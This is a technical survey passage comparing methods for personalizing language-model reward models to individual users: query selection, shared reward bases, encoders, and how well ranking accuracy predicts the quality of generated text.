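Poddar and colleagues report the same performance with half the queries in their main text, and in the appendix they compare about two selected queries with about eight random ones. They got both results in simulated control tasks and suggest that the approach could transfer to language models, but they didn't test it there. They also assume that a user's answers represent that user without noise. When they tested reversed answers, longer question sets gave more accurate rewards, so a questionnaire cut to two questions would probably be more sensitive to wrong answers.

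### UserAlign: narrowing a pool of responses

UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, only personalizes the output for one request, rather than learning a reward that works for future prompts. It generates a pool of 20 text responses or 40 images, and the user compares pairs until the method finds a good one. The reward is a linear function of a pretrained embedding, so the method needs no preference data from other users.

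Each round has three steps.

1. UserAlign finds the response that is best under the current estimate of the weights.
2. It looks for a challenger, the response that could beat the current best by the largest margin under any weights still in the confidence set.
3. If that margin is below a threshold $\epsilon$, it returns the current best. Otherwise the user compares the two.

The researchers tried two confidence sets. The first allows for Bradley–Terry noise and keeps all weights whose total loss is within a margin of the best fit. They prove that this version finds a nearly optimal response, and that the number of questions grows at most slightly faster than the square of the pool size. It was nearly useless in practice. In the 64-dimensional text experiments, the margin after 199 answers is above 1,000, but no permitted weights can have a loss above about 607, so the answers don't exclude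 any of them.

The second set, which UserAlign uses, treats every answer as correct. If the user prefers A to B, it discards all weights that would rank B higher. Each answer removes a large part of the space, but one mistaken click can permanently discard the user's true weights. The researchers argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task. But if users misjudged one pair in five, only a third would answer five questions without a mistake, and 11% would answer ten without one.

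In a test of UserAlign, 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk either played a persona or followed their own taste. Afterwards, they compared the selected response with the model's default one. The table shows how often they preferred the selected response. "Random pairs" means fitting the weights to comparisons of randomly chosen responses.

| Task and participants | Answers | Random pairs | UserAlign |
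|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, persona | 5 | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food advice, persona | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food advice, own taste | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food advice, own taste | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, persona | 10 | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Images, persona | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, own taste | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

UserAlign did best in every row, and for food advice it did at least as well with five answers as random pairs did with ten. Its lead was smaller when people followed their own taste, particularly for images. With 120 sessions per cell and standard errors of three to four points, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

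A simpler procedure might do just as well as UserAlign. The system could keep the winner of each comparison and compare it with a new, randomly chosen response, with no embedding or confidence set. After five answers, the winner is the best of six responses. If the default response is equally likely to hold any rank among all seven, a consistent user prefers the winner to it 6 times out of 7, or 86% of the time. This rises to 92% after ten answers and 95% after 20. In a simulation with a pool of 1,000 responses, UserAlign scored 87%, 91% and 97%.

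This knockout would also find the best of 20 responses with 19 comparisons, if the user is consistent. With $\epsilon=0$, UserAlign used 19 to 21 comparisons on average in the text simulations, and 49 for a pool of 40 images, where a knockout needs 39. The experiments clearly show that comparing random pairs is a poor way to search a pool. The researchers didn't compare UserAlign with a knockout, so we can't tell from these experiments whether modelling the user's taste helps.

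### Answers for one request or for all of them

UserAlign asks a new set of questions for every request, so someone who made 100 requests and answered five questions each time would answer 500 in total. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) contrasts this with the approach it studies, a short onboarding session whose answers help predict the user's choices on later prompts. It represents a new user as a mixture of earlier users and looks up those earlier users' judgments of visually similar designs.

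*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) also questions the user again for each task, but it uses earlier users' data to ask fewer questions. It learns which preferences tend to occur together, then picks the most informative questions about the criteria that matter for the task. If two preferences have a correlation of 0.8, learning one exactly removes 64% of the variance in the other. A good prior reduces the number of questions for a reward basis in the same way, and both approaches will need extra questions for a user with an unusual combination of tastes.

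Another option is to learn more from each answer. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) models a user who picks the best of $K$ responses. When all the responses look equally good, one choice among four random responses gives 1.5 times as much information about the weights as a choice between two. But the user has to read twice as much text, so pairs use the user's time better when responses are long.

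### PAL's theory

Chen and colleagues offer the clearest theoretical account of how shared data reduce what a new user must supply. Let $D$ be the size of the embedding, $K$ the number of prototypes, $N$ the number of training users and $m$ the number of answers from each user. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss for a new user exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}.$$

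The first term is the error in the shared distance measure and prototypes. It shrinks only as more people contribute training data. The second is the error in the new user's weights, and it depends on $K$ instead of $D$ because the method only has to place the user among the prototypes. For users in the training data, an earlier analysis by Canal and colleagues required a number of answers proportional to $D$. Chen and colleagues reduce this to $K$ once there are at least about $D^2$ training users.

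That condition is hard to meet. With an embedding of 1,000 numbers, $D^2$ is a million people, while PRISM has 1,500. The proof also assumes that $f$, the network that maps responses into the preference space, is linear, and that each user's weights are nonnegative and add up to one. It further assumes that the compared items are independent random points on a sphere, but two answers to the same prompt are usually much more alike than such points. The theorem covers PAL-A, whereas the main results on TL;DR and Pick-a-Pic come from PAL-B.

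With the constants restored, the bound is uninformative for ten answers. For two prototypes and a loss that changes by at most one unit per unit of reward, the second term is $3\sqrt{2/10}\approx1.34$, but the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take 1,800 answers. Bounds of this kind are usually very loose, so the useful part is how the error scales with $N$, $K$ and $m$.

PAL needed far less data in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On the TL;DR data relabelled by summary length, it was as accurate for new users as for users seen in training once each new user had given 20 answers, although one answer is in principle enough to tell the two types of user apart. In their simulations, where users could lie anywhere between the prototypes, it needed about 40.

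### What PReF's savings compare

Shenfeld and colleagues claim three different reductions in the number of answers PReF needs. In the introduction, they claim it needs up to 30 times fewer than the standard approach. They put the reduction at 25 times in a later section and at 2.7 times in their test of question selection.

The factor of 25 compares PReF with a reward model trained on one user's answers alone, which needed more than 500 of them to reach full performance. This factor corresponds to about 20 answers with PReF. The factor of 30 appears to rest on the same kind of comparison, although the caption calls the alternative "standard RLHF". The alternative can't be a pooled reward model, because a pooled model needs no answers from a new user and doesn't improve when that user answers more questions.

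PReF's 20 answers were to selected questions, so the 25-fold reduction already includes the 2.7-fold reduction from question selection. If both ratios hold at the same accuracy, the shared base functions cut the number of answers about ninefold, and question selection accounts for the rest.

The total number of answers also includes PReF's training data, and the training part of the simulated PRISM dataset holds about 70,000 choices. Asking each new user 20 questions instead of 500 saves 480 answers per person, so PReF collects fewer answers overall only after about 150 new users. A commercial product would pass that number quickly, but a hospital or a small firm with its own kind of text might not. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that PReF's accuracy kept improving as they added training data, so a developer who collects less shared data gets worse base functions.

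### How accuracy changes with more answers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on the Attributes dataset, averaging over five random seeds.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

These numbers are AUC-ROC scores according to the paper's text, but win rates over the original model's responses according to the caption. AUC-ROC measures how well predicted scores separate the two possible choices, and guessing gives 50%. Either way, PReF and VPL are level after five answers, and only PReF improves noticeably beyond ten. The 95% confidence intervals extend about two points either side, so even PReF's gain between 10 and 20 answers is uncertain.

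Bose and colleagues similarly found that LoRe's accuracy rose steadily on all three of their datasets as they gave each method more answers from unseen users, while the accuracy of VPL and PAL changed little. They report that the vectors representing users in VPL and PAL hardly moved as they added answers, which describes the problem but doesn't explain it.

*P-GenRM* (2026), which trains a language model to write out its judgment of a response for a given user, shows a sharper plateau. On choices from Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one past comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The paper suggests that three comparisons are the minimum for seeing whether a user is consistent, but that doesn't seem to explain why the benefit then stops so abruptly. By the arithmetic for a reward basis, accuracy should keep improving gradually well past four answers, so the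 plateau probably comes more from how this model uses examples than from how much information they contain.

### Why an encoder can stop improving

LoRe and PReF refit the user's weights by minimizing the user's loss again whenever new answers arrive. If the user's true reward is a weighted sum of the base functions and the questions cover every direction, the weights get arbitrarily close to their true values with enough answers. VPL's encoder instead applies a rule it learned from other users, usually from sets of no more than eight answers. If that rule is slightly wrong for this user, more answers don't correct it.

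Suppose, for example, that users' tastes vary around the population average with a variance of 1, and each answer measures a user's taste with an error variance of 4. With five answers, the best estimate moves 56% of the way from the population average to the average of the user's answers. With 20 answers, it moves 83% of the way. An encoder trained only on sets of five answers may still move 56% of the way even when given 20. The table compares the encoder's expected squared error with that of averaging the user's answers, which corresponds to refitting without a prior.

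| Answers | Encoder that always moves 56% | Refitting without a prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The encoder is better at first because it has learned what users are generally like. Its error then levels off near 0.20 because its estimates for unusual users stay too close to the typical user. A refitted model with a suitable prior would match the encoder at five answers and keep improving.

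An encoder trained on answer sets of many different sizes could instead learn to rely more on the user's answers as they accumulate. In a control task from Poddar and colleagues, where a robot tidies a kitchen, VPL became more accurate with more queries, partly because a larger set was more likely to include a question that separated the users. Lee and colleagues' encoder does account for the number of answers, since its estimated uncertainty shrinks with each one. But it still derives the user's position by averaging separately encoded comparisons, so any error that all the encodings share would remain.

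This explanation doesn't apply to PAL, which has no encoder and fits a new user's weights directly. PAL can only place users among its prototypes, so its accuracy will level off for anyone who falls outside them. Accuracy could also level off if the optimizer moves the weights too little from their starting point, which would fit what Bose and colleagues saw.

### The claims side by side

The results below use different users, questions and metrics, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. "Shared data" means the preference comparisons used to train the parts common to all users, excluding any data used earlier to train the underlying models.

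| Method and test | Answers per new user | Shared data | Users | Metric and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | 9 | 45,000 comparisons | Simulated | Ranking accuracy, 93–96% |
| LoRe, TL;DR | 50 | 2,000–3,000 comparisons | Real | Ranking accuracy, 66–67% |
| LoRe, PRISM | Fewer than 4 | About 2,500 comparisons | Real | Ranking accuracy, 71% |
| PReF, Attributes | 5, 10 or 20 | About 5,400 comparisons | Simulated | AUC-ROC or win rate, 77%, 83% or 85% |
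| PReF, volunteers | 15 | Base functions from Attributes | 28 real people | Win rate over GPT-4o, 67% |
| PAL-B, TL;DR relabelled by length | 10 | Relabelled comparisons of ten workers | Simulated | Ranking accuracy, 92% |
| VPL, UltraFeedback-P with two types | 8 | About 8,000 comparisons | Simulated | Ranking accuracy, 75–76% |
| VPL with selected questions, control tasks | About 2, instead of 8 | 5,000–10,000 annotated sets | Simulated | Task success, about equal |
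| UserAlign, food advice | 5 or 10 per request | None | Real | Win rate over the default response, 79–89% |
| UserAlign, images | 10 or 20 per request | None | Real | Win rate over the default image, 80–90% |

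## Whether better prediction of a user's choices gives better responses

Most of the results so far are ranking accuracies, which measure how often a reward model predicts a user's held-out choices, but chatbot users see only the text. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the methods that predict choices best also produce the most suitable text, and found almost no connection.

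### Four measures of success

Ranking accuracy tests the reward model alone. Policy accuracy, which Rezk and colleagues introduced, tests the whole scoring rule that steers generation. In reward-guided decoding, which adds a reward to the language model's score for each candidate token, a complete response scores

$$s_u(x,y)=\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,r_u(x,y_{\le t})\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance. Policy accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the user's chosen response has the higher $s_u$.

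The two measures can disagree because the sum includes the reward of every unfinished version of the response. Suppose two four-token responses are equally probable under the language model, and $\lambda=1$. The preferred response has rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2 after its successive tokens, as might happen with a joke that only works at the end. The other has a reward of 1 after every token. The reward model ranks the finished responses correctly, by 2 to 1, but the sums are 2 and 4, so the scoring rule gives the wrong response the higher score.

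Policy accuracy still only measures how a system ranks existing responses, and a system can rank two of them correctly without ever writing anything like the better one. A third measure compares newly generated text with what the user wrote for the same prompt. Rezk and colleagues mainly use ROUGE-1, which scores word overlap from 0 to 100. The most direct measure is the user's own judgment of the new text, but few studies collect it.

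### From ranking to guided decoding

Rezk and colleagues tested LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL, P-DPO and a simple method that trains a separate small network for each user. Their reward models were small (135 million parameters for TL;DR and 500 million for PRISM). The table shows some of the TL;DR results, as percentages, for guided language models of two sizes. PAL's reward model didn't support guided decoding.

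| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135 million parameters | Policy accuracy, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0 | – | – |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Separate network for each user | 76.8 | 50.0 | 55.1 |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Language model without guidance | – | 62.0 | 64.6 |

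Only LoRe clearly improved on the unguided language model. Rezk and colleagues compared the two measures using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. $\tau$ was 0.31 for the smallest language model, 0.08 for the middle one and 0.09 for the largest. At 0.08, the measures agree on the better method in 54% of pairs. With only eight methods, chance alone could produce values between about −0.57 and 0.57, so these results rule out a close link but not a moderate one.

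LoRe's success also needs qualifying, because its TL;DR users appear to be the simulated ones from PAL's tests, who always want either longer or shorter summaries. The numbers of users match (10 for training and 31 new), Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences as binary and stylistic, and the pooled model's 74% is close to the 70% it would get by always choosing the longer summary. Length is an unusually easy preference for policy accuracy to capture because the sum has a term for every token. A token reward that is positive for one type of user and negative for the other is enough to separate long responses from short ones. High policy accuracy on this test doesn't show that LoRe could steer a model towards short summaries, since guided decoding adds nearly the same length reward to every candidate token.

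Length may also distort the comparison with the unguided model. The unguided model's score is the average log-probability per token, while the guided scores, in their formulas, are sums over all tokens. This difference may partly explain why some methods fell below the unguided model.

Rezk and colleagues used PRISM participants' own choices, about 22 from each of 1,232 training users and 14 or 15 from each of 139 new users. The pooled reward model ranked responses more accurately than every personalized one. The main comparison uses one test choice per new user because policy accuracy is slow to compute, but the appendix gives ranking accuracy on the full test set.

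| Method | Ranking accuracy, one choice per user | Ranking accuracy, full test set | Policy accuracy, 0.5 billion parameters | Policy accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 77.9 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| PReF | 74.3 | 62.7 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 70.7 | 62.5 | – | – |
| VPL | 68.4 | 60.3 | 66.4 | 63.8 |
| LoRe, alternating updates | 67.2 | 60.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |
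| LoRe | 66.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 57.6 |

The pooled model's 13-point drop from the 139 choices to the full test set is too large to be chance if those choices were a random sample, so they were probably easier than the rest. The full test set is better evidence, and on it the pooled model leads PReF by only 1.8 points. That is still a poor result for personalization, which is supposed to improve on the pooled model.

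Kendall's $\tau$ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues point out that VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though it ranked responses much less accurately than the pooled model. But VPL led only with the two smaller language models, by about two points at most, and the pooled model was slightly ahead with 3 or 7 billion parameters. PReF is a clearer example of the mismatch, because it ranked responses better than VPL but had lower policy accuracy at every model size.

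### Writing titles for papers

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from a collection of researchers' abstracts and titles to test generated text directly. The system writes a title for each abstract, and they compare it with the real one. Each abstract also comes with a rejected title, taken from a paper with a similar abstract, so the same data can test ranking. The dataset has 485 training users and 126 new ones, with about 49 examples each.

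The table shows ROUGE-1 for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The last two rows use in-context learning, which involves no training. The prompt contains eight of the user's earlier examples, chosen at random or for their similarity to the new abstract.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
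| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating updates | 85.0% | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Similar examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

LoRe ranked titles 19 points less accurately than the pooled model, but its generated titles scored the same. The version of LoRe with alternating updates ranked titles as well as the pooled model but wrote worse ones than the unguided language model. Policy accuracy did not predict title scores any better. With the 3-billion-parameter language model, a second pooled model, which averages its reward over all tokens, reached 78% policy accuracy, ten points above the ordinary pooled model, but its titles scored only 36.4. Across all methods and sizes,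 Kendall's $\tau$ between ROUGE-1 and either ranking or policy accuracy was between −0.02 and −0.16.

The scores of LoRe and the pooled model differ by no more than 0.03 points at any size, and an average of separate per-user networks comes within 0.05 of both. Three such different reward models would hardly produce equally good titles unless the guidance barely affected which tokens the system chose. Rezk and colleagues set the guidance strength partly by ROUGE-1 and fluency, which could favour very weak guidance. Running the same decoder with $\lambda=0$ would show whether the guidance mattered. If it also scored 46.0 with the largest model, the small gain over the unguided row would come from the decoder, and the experiment would be little evidence of whether accurate rewards help when they do influence the choice of tokens.

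Rezk and colleagues also repeated a common test in which a reward model guides generation and then scores the result. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. High win rates from the reward model that guided the text are therefore almost no evidence that the text is better.

### What the title test can and can't measure

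A paper's title depends mostly on what the paper is about. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can rank the pair correctly by how well each title fits the abstract, without any information about the author's taste. The pooled model's 85% is therefore unsurprising. Many papers also have several authors, so the person in the dataset may not have chosen the title.

ROUGE-1 gives a low score to a good title if its words differ from those in the real one. If the real and generated titles both have ten words, each shared word is worth 10 points. At 7 billion parameters, in-context learning leads the best reward-guided method by 2.9 points, which would be about three more matching words across ten such titles.

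Still, in-context learning has a consistent advantage in models with 3 billion parameters or more, and this advantage grows with model size. Reward guidance did better with smaller models. Rezk and colleagues also found that using more than eight examples improved results further. They recommend that practitioners use retrieved examples rather than personalized reward models. The trend supports this advice, since current language models are much larger than 7 billion parameters and better at using long prompts.

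It is less clear how far the advice extends beyond titles. The examples in Pref-LaMP are titles the user wrote, and the system has to write another, whereas the chosen response in a typical preference dataset is a chatbot's text that the user liked slightly better than another. Dong and colleagues put three relevant past choices in the prompt of Llama 2 7B and found that it predicted new choices at close to chance. The earlier tests by Barreto and colleagues with two much stronger models were also discouraging. Using a stranger's titles as examples would be a useful control for Pref-LaMP, because any examples show the model what academic titles look like, and similar abstracts may supply words for the new title regardless of who wrote them.

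### Why papers rank the methods differently

Four groups have compared LoRe with a pooled model on PRISM participants' own choices. The table gives ranking accuracy for unseen users. For the tests by Rezk and colleagues, it shows the better version of LoRe.

| Tested by | Features for the reward model | Pooled | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Frozen embeddings from an existing reward model | 61.0 | 71.0 |
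| Cai and colleagues | Frozen embeddings from an existing reward model | 64.2 | 63.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| Rezk and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 60.3 |

Only LoRe's own paper reports a gain, while three independent tests found none. Different features can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Cai and colleagues also used embeddings from an existing reward model. Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's published code doesn't reproduce the PRISM result, and point to a known problem in how the code prepares the dataset. The three tests and the failed reproduction are good reasons to disregard the ten-point improvement.

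The test by Rezk and colleagues wasn't entirely fair to LoRe either. The original method builds on a reward model already trained to predict what people generally like, and on PRISM it adds a penalty for moving too far from that model. Rezk and colleagues trained the reward model from a small language model and left out the penalty.

PReF's results conflict for a different reason. Shenfeld and colleagues, who introduced PReF, found that it beat a pooled model by 10 to 15 points of AUC-ROC with fewer than ten answers. But they used the simulated version of PRISM, in which 50 users judge each pair. PReF's starting point relies on this overlap, which the real choices lack. Rezk and colleagues also had to modify PReF to score one response at a time, which guided decoding requires.

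PAL's ranking varies even more between studies. Shenfeld and colleagues measured 61% for PAL and 85% for PReF after 20 answers on their Attributes dataset, whereas Rezk and colleagues measured 87% for PAL and 65% for PReF on TL;DR. PAL's prototypes suit a population with two opposite tastes, as in TL;DR, better than the 84 combinations of traits in Attributes. Tuning may matter as well. Shenfeld and colleagues gave every method eight tuning experiments and 500 training steps, but PAL ended up with a learning rate one hundredth of the others', so it could have been undertrained.

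Dong and colleagues compared eight approaches and got yet another ranking. A shared model with a learned embedding for each user came first overall, and was up to 6% better than a separate reward model for each user, which came second. The separate models had enough training data because each dataset had only five to eight users and between 53,000 and 333,000 comparisons. On P-SOUPS, where users disagree about nearly everything, the best and worst methods differed by up to 36%. On TL;DR, all except the prompt-based method did about equally well.

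Much of the conflict therefore comes from the data. Personalized methods do well when simulated users disagree strongly and never contradict themselves, or when each user supplies many choices. With a dozen or so real choices per person, a well-trained pooled model is hard to outperform. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to create synthetic preference datasets for VPL, and they leave more realistic data to future work.

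### Choosing among a model's own responses

Best-of-N sampling scores only finished responses, so it avoids one cause of the mismatch between ranking and generation. Zhang and He (2026) found in *Test-Time Personalization* that it can still fail. They gave a language model examples of a user's writing and had it write up to 30 versions of headlines, paper titles, abstracts, product reviews and posts. They defined the quality of each version as its ROUGE score against the user's own text and trained reward models to predict that score.

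If a reward model's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality, and quality has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen response has an expected quality of about

$$\mu+\rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N},$$

where $c$ is a constant. For normally distributed quality, the best of 30 responses is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. A reward model with a correlation of 0.2 gains only 0.4 standard deviations, and one with a negative correlation does worse than picking at random.

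Reward models can have a good average correlation and still be useless for some users. Zhang and He trained a separate reward model for each user and found that a quarter of those for product reviews gave nearly the same score to every candidate. They call this user-level collapse and measure it by counting users with a correlation below 0.1. A pooled reward model had no such users and selected better reviews overall, although its average correlation was slightly lower (0.40 against 0.43).

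The other failure occurs within individual prompts. On paper titles, the pooled model's scores correlated negatively with quality for 46% of prompts, and the user-specific models' scores did so for 37%. Random scores would correlate negatively with quality for about half of prompts, so the pooled model's 46% looks more like a lack of useful information than a systematic preference for bad titles, although Zhang and He call these negative correlations reward hacking.

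They combine both failures in one formula. If $\alpha$ is the share of collapsed users and $\beta$ the share of prompts with a negative correlation, the effective correlation is

$$\rho_{\text{eff}}=(1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\bar\rho_+-\beta\,\lvert\bar\rho_-\rvert\big],$$

where $\bar\rho_+$ and $\bar\rho_-$ are the average correlations on the other prompts and on the negative ones. For example, with $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.3$ and average correlations of 0.5 and −0.3, it is $0.8\times(0.35-0.09)\approx0.21$, less than half of the 0.5 that the model achieves where it works.

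Their solution is to have each user's reward model predict a variance $v$ as well as a mean $m$ for the quality $q$ of a response. The main part of the loss is

$$\tfrac12\log v+\frac{(q-m)^2}{2v}.$$

The gradient with respect to the predicted mean $m$ is $(m-q)/v$, so examples the model can't predict, which get a large variance $v$, have less influence on training. An additional loss teaches the model to separate the best candidates from the rest. The choice of response depends only on $m$.

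Averaged over the five tasks, the share of users with collapse fell from 15% to zero, and the share of prompts with negative correlations fell from 25% to 6%. With 30 candidates, the new reward models achieved 51–84% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. On three of the five tasks, choosing among 5 to 10 candidates was enough to beat fine-tuning a language model for each user.

The ordinary user-specific models had the same additional loss, so the improvement seems to come from predicting the variance. Zhang and He's explanation of why the collapse stopped is less convincing. They say a large variance weakens the gradient for users whose quality scores are hard to predict, but the collapsed users in their data had scores that hardly varied, which should lead to a small variance and a stronger gradient.

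These results come from the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories on each task, and the method isn't meant for new users with little data. ROUGE is also both the training target and the main measure of success. But the reward models learn from candidates written by the language model, which is the kind of text they later choose between. Rezk and colleagues trained theirs to tell apart the real titles of different papers, which is poor preparation for choosing between several titles for the same paper.

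### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test intended to predict how useful a reward model will be for generation. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. Each question comes with a rubric listing what that person wants the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it.

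Human raters gave the chosen responses an average of about 4.9 out of 5 on the rubric and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected responses also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness, depending on the subject, although Ma and colleagues say the responses are otherwise of similar quality. A reward model could use the difference in helpfulness without any information about the user.

The top score was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. The main test doesn't show the models any information about the user, so this score doesn't measure personalization. With the rubric, the same model scored 98–99%, which shows how much there is to gain from knowing what the user wants. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to predict the rubric from those questions recovered the lost accuracy and often improved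 on the original score.

To test whether higher benchmark accuracy predicts better text, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among 16 responses and to train a small language model. Another language model judged the results against the rubrics. The Spearman correlation (from −1 to 1) between the reward models' rankings by benchmark accuracy and by judged text quality was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. For two earlier sets of personalized comparisons, the correlations were lower, at 0.03 to 0.14. With six models, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance, though Ma and colleagues call the connection strong. The least accurate reward model, which scored 49–59% on the benchmark, came second for both uses.

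The training experiment also left out the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Two of the six trained models scored lower on average than the untrained one, and the missing penalty may have caused part of that drop.

### Describing the user in words

A reward model can also represent a user by a written description, which the user can read and correct. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) create such a description from a user's choices in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*.

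1. A language model guesses why the user preferred each response. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction and keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices.
2. The model turns the remaining explanations into a short persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the system searches for the past choices that are most useful as examples.

The result is a prompt for a language model judge. Ryan and colleagues tested it on 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 models. The confidence intervals are about ±4–6 points on Chatbot Arena and ±1–2 points on PRISM.

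| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8 billion | Chatbot Arena, 70 billion | PRISM, 8 billion | PRISM, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without user information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Judge with persona only | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Judge with persona and examples | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| VPL | 54.9 | – | 58.2 | – |
| PAL | 56.7 | – | 54.2 | – |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
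| Pooled reward model with persona | 67.3 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 64.0 |

With the larger judge, all of the improvement came from the examples. The persona alone was no better than no user information, and examples without a persona scored 62.0% and 57.8%. The personas also seem rather generic. When another model compared the 70-billion-parameter model's personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted, it found a strong match in 56% of the correct pairings and 46–47% of random ones.

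The pooled reward model won again, but the comparison favored it because it trained on much larger, unfiltered versions of both datasets. Ryan and colleagues had also selected test pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, which makes the test especially hard for judges of that kind. Even so, adding a persona to the pooled model made no clear difference.

*P-GenRM* trains a model to write the description and the assessment together. For each new prompt, the model infers a persona suited to the situation, derives weighted criteria and scores the responses against them. In training, the model first imitates worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for predicting the user's choice and for writing criteria that cover the user's stated preferences. The last stage introduces harder comparisons.

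To reduce the effect of a bad guess about the user, *P-GenRM* can write $m$ assessments and add $n$ more based on the histories of similar users:

$$s=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\text{own}}+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n s_j^{\text{similar}}.$$

The two averages have equal weight no matter how much is known about the user. This may help a new user, but it could disadvantage someone with a long history and unusual tastes. The *P-GenRM* abstract reports an average gain of 2.31% over earlier methods on personalized reward benchmarks, and about 3% more from the additional assessments. As with SynthesizeMe, these gains are in predicting choices, and the studies of guided decoding give little reason to assume that the text would improve as much.

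### What real users preferred

Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to judge text that PReF had personalized for them. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalized revision of it. The volunteers didn't know that the task had two parts.

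Participants preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. If all 420 judgments were independent, the interval would be about half as wide, so people must have differed a lot. Some chose the personalized response nearly every time, and others were almost indifferent.

PReF produced the text by having GPT-4o revise its first answer in many styles, such as formal and enthusiastic, and picking the version with the highest predicted reward for that user. The study didn't include revisions chosen by a pooled reward model or with another volunteer's weights, so some of the 67% may come from the extra revision or from styles that most of these volunteers liked. The study is still valuable because PReF's base functions came entirely from simulated users, and real people liked the results.

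Users can also write down what they want. PRISM participants had each written instructions for a chatbot, and Shenfeld and colleagues compared responses that followed those instructions with PReF's. Responses that followed the instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with an unpersonalized response, while PReF's won 76.7% after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten.

This comparison favours PReF because a language model played the participants, both supplying the answers and judging the responses. PReF had learned its base functions from thousands of choices by simulated participants of the same kind, while the written instructions had no such advantage. The model following those instructions was also fairly small, with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have followed them better. Because the judgments were simulated, the comparison doesn't show which responses the participants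 themselves would prefer.

### Effects on safety and reasoning

A reward model that adapts to one person may become worse at judging things that matter to everyone. Dong and colleagues call this the personalization tax. They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, fine-tuned a copy on each user's choices, and tested the copies on RewardBench, a general benchmark.

With users from PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS, the copies predicted the user's choices much better, but accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. With the TL;DR workers, who mostly agree with each other, neither prediction nor accuracy changed much. For the PersonalLLM user who agrees with the majority on only a third of pairs, the pooled model failed to predict the user's choices, but the user's own copy succeeded.

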